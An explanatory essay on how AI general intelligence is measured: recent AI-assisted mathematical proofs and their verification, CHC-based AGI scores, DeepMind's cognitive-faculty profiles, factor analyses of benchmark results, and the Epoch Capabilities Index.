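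In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more generally against reading much into such results. Writing before the autumn of 2026, they argued that proofs of Erdős problems came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques at speed, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Obscurity can't explain this result, because the hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

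The point about recombination is harder to dismiss. In October, OpenAI proved that Yang–Mills theory, a part of fundamental physics, rests on sound mathematics. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that ten people like Balaban would have completed the proof by the 1990s. But people also make discoveries by combining known techniques, and a person or system that can do so where generations of experts could not has an ability that no examination tests. The Riemann proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet tell how many new ideas it contains.

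### What outsiders have checked

The Riemann proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong thing. For example, a file presented as a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes might prove only that every even number that is the sum of two primes is the sum of two primes. The computer would accept this proof even though the statement is trivial.

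The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers both the theorem's statement and the steps of its proof. Volunteers compiled all 17 million lines, used two independent tools to confirm that the theorem was the one experts had already vetted, and ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages. The communities declared full confidence in the proof one day after it was announced. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check and also found no errors. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes his explanation for human readers, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still rested on thirteen statements it did not prove. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved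 on that date. The institute's million-dollar prize requires publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

Other results have been checked less completely. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, so the model may have produced two different proofs. For Yang–Mills, five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that the formal proof addresses the right problem. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version, which OpenAI had not released when they reported in November.

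The largest and least examined set of results is the 722 manuscripts on 372 problems that OpenAI published on 6 October, all from an unreleased model. OpenAI withdrew three a day later because of a sign error and revised 14 more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, though as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the figure as 42% at the end of November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some to contain serious mistakes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his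 field, and considered seven relevant. Only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

### What research mathematics leaves untested

OpenAI published only its model's successes, whereas an examination also counts wrong answers. OpenAI says it gave the model about 4,000 problems, which would make the success rate around 9%, or somewhat higher if it held back minor results. Sutherland wants the failures published too, because without them nobody can work out which kinds of problem the model fails to solve.

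How much of the work the model did itself is also uncertain. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results. The Riemann proof was a collaboration, though Alpöge writes in a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Claude "far outpaced" him towards the end.

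Mathematics also suits these systems unusually well. A model can test its attempts in Lean, discard the failures and try again, and nothing in the outside world changes while it does so. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that this ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, and that a model could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even within mathematics, writing for other people is a separate skill. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the October manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

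AI research is one field where mathematical skill might transfer quickly. On 24 November OpenAI published a claimed proof about the fastest possible way to multiply large matrices, which takes up much of the computing in AI training. Doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the usual method, but would multiply it by a little under five with the new one, for large enough matrices. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) cautions that any practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware. If it did make training cheaper, that would be a small case of the feedback that Chalmers's argument depends on, and an assessor could measure it directly.

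Astra produced little of this record. The October manuscripts came from the same unreleased model as the Navier–Stokes proof, and the Riemann proof came from Anthropic's Claude. Astra's FrontierMath score and its ten results from August are together strong evidence that it can solve mathematical problems that almost no one alive can. Brockman's claim is broader, because it would also have to hold for ordinary office work, where there is seldom one correct answer.

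## Intelligence as a profile of human mental abilities

Office work draws on many abilities, such as remembering what a colleague said last week, following a conversation and noticing that a plan has stopped working. Psychologists have spent more than a century mapping such abilities in people, and two groups of AI researchers have used their findings to design tests for machines. The tests produce a profile with a separate score for each ability, so an excellent score in mathematics doesn't hide a lack of memory unless someone averages the two.

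### How psychologists map abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as linking unrelated words in memory or scanning a picture for a shape. The middle level contains broad abilities, including reasoning, memory and processing speed, and the top level is the general factor. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, notes that nearly all major IQ tests of the past thirty years follow this scheme.

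The levels come from factor analysis, a statistical method used to look for a small number of underlying abilities that could explain how test scores correlate. Suppose a thousand adults take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. Vocabulary and general knowledge correlate at 0.7, as do rotation and folding, but each verbal test correlates at only 0.3 with each spatial test. Factor analysis would suggest two broad abilities, one verbal and one spatial. Because the verbal and spatial tests still correlate a little, it would also suggest a more general ability above both.

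Correlations of this kind describe how people differ from one another. Almost every healthy adult can remember this morning's breakfast, so this ability hardly affects the correlations, but a machine may lack it.

### The AGI score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts CHC theory for machines. It defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its mental abilities. It starts from a theory of human abilities on the grounds that people are the only existing example of general intelligence. Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who has done much to develop CHC theory, is a co-author.

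They divide general intelligence into ten components, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Count the "r"s in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about a geometric sequence | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden rule for sorting cards from feedback | 0 | 7 |
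| Working memory | Put the nonsense words from a short list in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
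| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each component consists of narrower abilities, many with their own pass marks. To earn the 2 points for common sense, a system must score above 85% on a benchmark about everyday physical situations and above 80% on one about moral common sense, with no internet search and no partial credit. A system can earn the 2 points for science by getting the top grade in two of the American Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which school students take for university credit. Scoring 4 out of 6 on essay questions from a graduate admissions test earns all 3 points for writing.

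Hendrycks and colleagues use these benchmarks only to illustrate the tasks and did not produce a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time and rewording questions to catch memorised answers. This makes the score harder to train for, but two careful graders may give the same model different totals.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Of those points, 10 came from seeing and hearing, which GPT-4 could not do at all, 7 from reasoning and 6 from mathematics. Both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories. In retrieval, both scored 4 out of 6 for producing ideas fluently but 0 out of 4 for accuracy, because they often stated falsehoods as facts.

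The weights are poorly suited to safety assessment. Planning, which is close to the centre of Bostrom's idea of intelligence, is worth 1 point, the same as recognising letters in words. A model could go from very bad to expert at planning a cyberattack with little change in its AGI score.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the definition's website in August 2026, so GPT-6 Astra had no official score when Brockman made his claim. If Forrester is right that Astra's learning lasts only one session, Astra cannot score more than 90 unless a grader counts saved notes as memory.

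### What the average conceals

The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. Other ways of combining the scores lower the total more when a component is weak. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and the harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals. The strictest rule uses the lowest score as the total.

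| Rule | Nine at 90%, one at 0% | Nine at 90%, one at 10% | All ten at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 81% | 82% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 72% | 60% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Weakest component | 0% | 10% | 60% |

The uneven systems score well above the balanced one under the arithmetic mean and well below it under the weakest-component rule. The choice of rule also affects how much progress is measured. When the missing ability rises from 0% to 10%, the overall score rises by one point under the arithmetic mean and by 72 points under the geometric mean.

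Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which makes an arithmetic mean an odd choice for the total score. They acknowledge the problem, noting that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for storing memories would have a form of amnesia, and so recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. They chose equal weights to reward breadth and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

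Fourati proposes a compromise, based on a formula that covers all four rules:

AGIₚ = [ (s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n ]^(1/p)

Here the s terms are the component scores and n is the number of components. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p approaches −∞. Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. Fourati's starting figure of 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

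These lower figures look more precise than they are. When p is zero or negative, a zero in any component would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. The choice of number affects the result, and we couldn't determine the right one by testing the system's memory. In the first column of the table, replacing the zero with 1% gives a geometric mean of 57%, while replacing it with 0.0001% gives 23%.

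Fourati also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which ranged from about 10% to 18%. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things. The best models have since scored above 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but a system without long-term memory could not score that high on Fourati's measure.

The weakest-component rule is right for a system whose weakest ability blocks its use, but it should cover only the abilities that the job requires. A clinic's booking assistant that forgets every patient overnight can't follow up on yesterday's calls, however good it is at mathematics, but its inability to hum a tune doesn't matter. Applied to all ten components, the rule would also be a poor measure of danger, because it would give zero to a system that could break into the clinic's computers but couldn't process sound. An assessor should instead ask which abilities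 an attack requires and whether the system has enough of each. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately from AGI, and say that such strategically important systems could arrive before or after it.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's version. It draws on laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thought. Shane Legg, a co-author, had helped devise the universal intelligence formula nearly twenty years earlier.

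They propose eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching approach

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones. Mathematics and speed have no faculties of their own, though together they make up a fifth of the AGI score used by Hendrycks and colleagues. That score has no separate component for metacognition or attention, and it spreads social skills across several components. Both groups started from research on human minds, so that research evidently supports more than one list.

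To evaluate a system, testers first give it a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, and an independent body checks the tasks and results. The testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they work out what percentage of those adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

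The result is ten percentiles with no overall score. Burnell and colleagues suggest reading them in a way that works much like the weakest-component rule. They regard a system that scores below the human median on even one faculty as having a significant weakness, and say that a system that lags behind people on any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence.

Few people would be above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, about one in eleven would be. Falling below the median on some faculties therefore doesn't make a system less general than a typical person. Today's models differ from people in how far below the median they can fall, and a percentile can hide that too. If everyone in the sample scores between 95 and 100 on a simple memory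 test, a system that scores 94 and one that scores 0 are both at the zeroth percentile.

### What the competition produced

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems because they consider existing benchmarks inadequate for profiling real ones. Many benchmarks are public, so models may have trained on the answers, and some faculties have few good tests. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a public competition on Kaggle, a Google platform for data science contests, offering $200,000 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

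Turn Bench, one of the winners in the executive functions track, is a set of simple games in which a good player has to change plan. In the farm games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later, and the target changes midway. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and in some versions these relationships later reverse. zxsimon, in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, describes how a Claude Haiku model spent five in-game days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided it had to finish what it had started.

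This finding is more useful than a low mark because it shows that the model noticed the problem but did not act on it. The human comparison is much more limited than DeepMind's protocol requires. zxsimon had five human testers, all of whom found the battle games easy. zxsimon also could not be sure that the models were performing as well as they could, and doubts that Turn Bench results predict performance at real work.

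For metacognition, zxsimon suggested measuring a model's confidence with bets, since the confidence it states may have no influence on what it does. Suppose a correct answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $4 and declining to answer costs nothing. A model trying to maximize its winnings should answer only if it is more than 80% sure. By varying the stakes, a tester can infer the model's confidence from its choices, provided that it is trying to maximize its winnings.

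In November DeepMind launched another benchmark on Kaggle, Humanity's First Exam. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) announced it along with a second contest. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) explains that the benchmark's 544 prompts test whether models answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time, not just once. An average score for each faculty would give little information about this kind of reliability.

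### Whether human categories fit machines

A score for a human ability is useful because we can use it to predict performance on tasks that the test did not include. Someone who can repeat a long list of numbers will probably also do well at remembering a list of words. Psychologists have found that such results correlate in people, but we cannot assume that they correlate in a language model.

GPT-5's results show that a single score for a broad ability can hide large differences within it. Its 4 out of 10 for working memory consists of 2 out of 2 for text, 0 out of 2 for sound, 1 out of 4 for images and 1 out of 2 for tasks that combine them. This total would mislead a firm that wanted the model to track changes to a written list or to remember voices. Poor hearing might explain the zero for sound, in which case the test did not isolate memory. Scores for auditory processing are just as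 uneven, with full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm.

Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some parts of human cognition don't matter for machines and that machines will have abilities that people lack. Current models, for instance, take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. They reply that their framework covers what a system can do, not how it does it, and is only a starting point. This is a good defence of the profile as a description, but it doesn't justify using a model's results on one memory task to predict its results on another. That requires evidence that the results correlate in models.

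They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown how each faculty relates to practical work, so the profile lacks demonstrated predictive validity. They insist that anyone deploying a system should also test it on the actual job. Propensities need separate tests because a profile of abilities doesn't measure how readily a system takes risks.

### Which humans to compare with

The assessment of a system can change with the people it is compared with, as it did for GPT-4's bar examination result. DeepMind's sample of adults with a secondary education is a fairly low standard for specialist work. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers rarely hire people at random and look for specialists. DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI framework compared systems with skilled adults.

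Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 95% of adults with a secondary education but better than only 30% of lawyers. A law firm should care about the second figure. Someone assessing the risk of misuse may need a third comparison, with the people likely to misuse the model. A model that writes malicious software worse than most professionals could still greatly help an attacker with little programming skill.

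Hendrycks and colleagues' "well-educated adult" is closer to an ideal than to a measured group of people. They set pass marks without giving the whole battery to a group of people. They explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, not merely someone with a degree. The top Advanced Placement grade often puts a student at or above the 80th percentile of those who take the exam, so many history graduates could probably not earn the science points through Advanced Placement exams. By this standard, a system could fall short of AGI and still score higher than most of its users.

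### Tools that fill a gap

People use notebooks and reference books to make up for poor memories, and AI systems can do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". One is to put everything the model might need, such as all of a firm's software, into its context window (the text it can take in at once). Another is to have it search a database instead of relying on its unreliable recall.

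They give several reasons not to count these as the missing abilities. Very long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and don't extend well to jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. Searching a database retrieves facts but does not give the model a growing memory of its own dealings with people. A system that depends on such aids may therefore look more general than it is, and fail when the aids no longer suffice. They would accept a memory module that adjusted the model's internal settings as it gained experience, so they do not object to added parts as such. Their case depends largely on the testable claim that notes and searches will fail on long jobs.

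Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the bare model would not reflect what customers will get. But they recognise that a history test becomes a test of internet searching if the system can look up the answers. They recommend deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving human participants the same ones.

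Testing a model without its notes is useful to a developer who wants to know why it keeps forgetting instructions. An assessor deciding whether to release the model should test it with them, because users will have them. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much memory features can add. An assessor who saw a zero for long-term memory might wrongly conclude that a system could not keep up a month-long attack on a hospital, even though it could do so if it had a file to record what it had tried.

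## Whether one quantity lies behind the test scores

A profile of separate scores is easier to use if the assessor knows how strongly the scores are correlated. If systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the others, a few results can replace many, and "intelligence" could name whatever the tests share. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether one such quantity lies behind people's test scores. AI researchers began applying their methods to language models around 2023, once there were enough models to compare.

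### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject, such as classics, tended to do well in others, such as mathematics, and also tended to be better at telling musical notes apart. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in almost every large collection of mental tests. Spearman proposed that each score depends partly on one general ability, which he called g, and partly on an ability specific to that test. Factor analysis grew out of his attempts to separate the two.

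Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, mental rotation and memory, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. The tester rescales the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 1, making 4 in total. Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores, called the first component, that captures as much of this total as possible. The best weights are equal because the tests all correlate equally. The first component has a variance of 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8, which is 70% of the total. The other three components account for 10% each.

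That 70% depends on the method and the number of tests as well as on the people tested. Component analysis includes luck and test-specific skill in its total, whereas factor analysis counts only what the tests share and would attribute 60% of the variance in the same data to the general factor. With ten tests instead of four, all still correlating at 0.6, the first component would account for 64%. Even with four unrelated tests, it would account for 25%. Percentages from studies with different methods and numbers of tests are therefore only roughly comparable.

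### Four ways to get the same correlations

Spearman's explanation fits the example if g accounts for 60% of the variance in each test. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, showed that a general factor can appear without any general ability. If the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated elements and each test draws on 600 of them at random, any two tests will share about 360 elements, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 (360/600).

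Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and strengthen one another as a child grows. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from books, which teach her more words. In a simple version of this "mutualism" model, each of the four abilities ends at its own natural limit, plus about 0.18 of a point for every point the child has in each of the other three. If the limits are unrelated and vary equally, the adult abilities again correlate at 0.6.

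The correlations are the same in all these cases, so analyzing them cannot show which explanation is right, but other evidence might. For example, if mutualism is correct, teaching a young child more words should eventually help her in other subjects, while Spearman's model gives no reason to expect that.

Language models' test scores may also correlate because training a larger model on more data usually raises its scores on every test at once. Suppose half the models in a study are old and average 40 points on each of four tests, while the other half are new and average 64. Within each half, the four scores are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the whole group, every pair of tests correlates at about 0.6, but someone choosing between two new models could not use one score to predict another. Testing children of all ages together would have the same effect,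 so psychologists compare children with others of their own age.

Developers are better placed than psychologists to separate these causes, because they can train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect, such as the amount of computer code, and see which scores change.

### Factor studies of language models

An early study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors behind language models' test scores, named comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. A later review of this work, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), reports that comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), so this factor probably reflected model size in part.

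David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). They found one general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on both, with diminishing returns. They called the general factor "artificial general ability", and in their subtitle they ask whether it indicates intelligence or achievement. This is similar to Chollet's distinction between the ability to acquire skills and the skills themselves.

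In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the test scores of about a hundred public models. One component accounted for roughly 80% of the variance, and three accounted for about 97%. Within a family of models trained in the same way, general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training, as we would expect if scale raises every score together.

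Later studies that repeat the exercise with newer models and harder tests include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*.

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* | 29 | 27 | 33% of the variance the tests share |
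| *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |

The highest figure comes from the study with the fewest models and tests. Even in that study, scores on a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge hardly correlated (0.04). The researchers who report the 75% figure present it partly as a criticism of current benchmarks. They think many of these tests measure the same thing, and propose more basic cognitive tasks to fill the gaps.

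The variety of tests may also explain why one early study found three factors and another found one. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that a factor study can reveal the structure of a mind only if its tests cover most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set of tests for people, and machines may need a different set.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 95%, for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. But the calculation appears to standardise each model's scores across the tasks, rather than each task's scores across the models. If so, the result mainly shows that the models tend to do badly on the same tasks, and is weak evidence about whether a model that is good at one task is good at the others.

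The first component is usually smaller when individual questions are analysed, because whether a model gets one question right is partly luck. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed two programming benchmarks question by question. The first component accounted for 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench. In BigCodeBench, the second component separated models specialised for code from general-purpose ones. From the third component onwards, the results depended on which models were included. Researchers who treat every small factor as an ability may therefore be labelling patterns that are specific to their sample of models.

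### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI found similar agreement when it compared how benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, and it differed only slightly between pairs from the same field and pairs from different fields. Epoch cautions that differences in release date inflate such figures. One of its data series runs from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to a Claude model from late 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

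Its component analysis also found a second dimension, weaker than the first and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at long computer tasks, such as office work and operating a desktop, but relatively poor at understanding images and video and at very hard mathematics. The author had no good name for this combination until a colleague recognised it as a description of Claude. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and GPT-5 scored lowest. Epoch had filled in missing results using those of similar models, which may make the tests look more alike than they are, so the second dimension could be larger than the analysis found.

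The post describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs success at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers raise them all because customers want models that can do everything. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

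Later results fit this only partly. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the advantage in software had lasted through most generations of Claude, while the weakness in mathematics might be shrinking. General ability might have spread to mathematics, or Anthropic might have started to train for it. Outsiders can't tell which from public scores, because they don't know what a model was trained on.

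### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch turns the shared dimension into a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026. The method resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. Each benchmark also has a slope, α, which says how quickly scores rise with capability. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, the predicted score is:

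predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores at once. The next table shows what the formula predicts for two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's capability | Benchmark with difficulty 150 | Benchmark with difficulty 165 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 12% | 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 5% |
| 160 | 88% | 27% |
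| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The easier benchmark clearly separates the two weaker models but barely separates the strongest two, and the harder benchmark does the reverse. If the models in the middle take both benchmarks, the computer can calculate how much harder one benchmark is than the other. It can then compare the weakest model with the strongest even if they have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced this method and used it to track progress over periods longer than any single benchmark stays useful.

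Epoch AI chose the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a point has meaning only relative to those models. A 10-point gain is half the distance between them. Epoch compares the index to an IQ test, but a score of 100 is roughly the level of a small open model from 2023, not the human average as it is for IQ. If Epoch's formula is right, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. Scores also shift slightly as Epoch adds results.

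GPT-4 scored about 126 when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and it held the highest score for roughly a year, longer than any model since. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. It dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024.

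The index is much better for showing trends like these than for identifying the top model. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 5 scored 161.6, each with a 90% interval nearly six points wide. A different selection of tests can also change the order. In November Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on a rival index, although GPT-6.2 Astra led on robotics and on building interactive 3D scenes. By then GPT-6.2 Sol matched the original GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

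### What one number predicts

A single score can be useful outside the tests that produced it. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human needs to do it. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months.

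According to Aigazine, an AI news site, Epoch's index accounted for 92% of the variance in METR's results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Some accounted for more than the index did, but none of these had more than 13 models in common with METR's results, so their higher figures may be due to chance. An average over many tests is a sensible basis for a forecast because the peculiarities of each test partly cancel out.

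The 92% is a less reliable guide to any one model. It describes a series in which time horizons grew from seconds to hours, and a forecast can follow that rise closely while still missing individual models by a wide margin. Epoch predicted about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, while METR measured about five. METR's estimate was very uncertain, so the gap is only weak evidence against the forecast.

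GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored half a point apart on Epoch's index, but Opus 5 scored nearly four times as high as Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Part of that gap may exist because the harness discarded Sol's reasoning. Still, an assessor with only the index would have expected the two models to do about equally well.

The Claudiness post suggested looking for this kind of disagreement by giving models an unusual test that they were not trained for and checking whether the results follow general capability. It is hard to tell which tests are unusual without seeing the training data. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention than others, so the well-known exceptions may exaggerate how often the index fails. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced one candidate, a complex board game that tests whether models learn from experience, and the models struggled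 with it.

### Prediction from a profile of abilities

Lexin Zhou and colleagues tried a more detailed kind of forecast in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025). They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, covering kinds of reasoning, fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. A language model used each scale to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on the questions and defined a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeded half the time.

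Suppose two models have the same average score, but one has ability levels of 4.5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and the other has 3 in knowledge and 4.5 in reasoning. A new question needs level 2 knowledge and level 4 reasoning. Judged by their average score, both models have the same chance of answering correctly, but their separate ability levels suggest that the first will probably fail and the second will probably succeed.

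Zhou and colleagues used only the ratings to predict whether models such as GPT-4o would answer an unseen question correctly, and about 88% of their predictions were right. Their method did better than predictors that worked directly from the questions' text, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks. However, the 88% should be compared with a baseline, because if a model gets 80% of questions right, a forecaster who always predicts success will be right 80% of the time.

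The ratings also showed that one benchmark of logical reasoning, based on civil service examinations, requires specialist knowledge too, so a model could fail it without being bad at logic. A single difficulty value for the whole benchmark would hide this.

Epoch's index can estimate how a new model will do on a benchmark that other models have already taken, but it can't place a new benchmark on its scale until some models have been tested on it. Zhou and colleagues estimate difficulty from the questions themselves, so they can forecast results on a new set of questions before any model has been tested on them. A firm that wants to use a model on its own invoices is closer to this second situation, though it would have to rate a sample of its tasks first, which is much more work than looking up one number.

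Nobody has shown how much the profile adds to a good single score, because Zhou and colleagues did not compare their forecasts with Epoch's. The profile's advantage should be largest when a job demands much more of some abilities than others, and when the models differ in kind and not just in size. Zhou and colleagues also used questions whose answers could be marked right or wrong. A month of office work contains few such questions, and one early mistake can spoil all the work that follows.

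### What a general factor justifies

A strong general factor justifies forecasts about similar models on similar tasks. If a new language model scores 10 points above another on Epoch's index, a firm can reasonably expect it to do better on an untried programming or science benchmark. The forecast is weaker when the models' scores are closer, or when the work is less like the tests. GPT-6 Astra's low ranking on the workplace tasks of GDPval-AA is an example of the second limit.

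Correlations among test scores do not justify the claim that models contain one mechanism called intelligence. The same correlations would appear if developers trained separate skills in parallel, or if the models differed in size. This matters for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, which requires improvements in one system to feed into the design of the next. A common factor that exists because companies pay to improve every skill separately would not provide that feedback, however much of the variance it explained.

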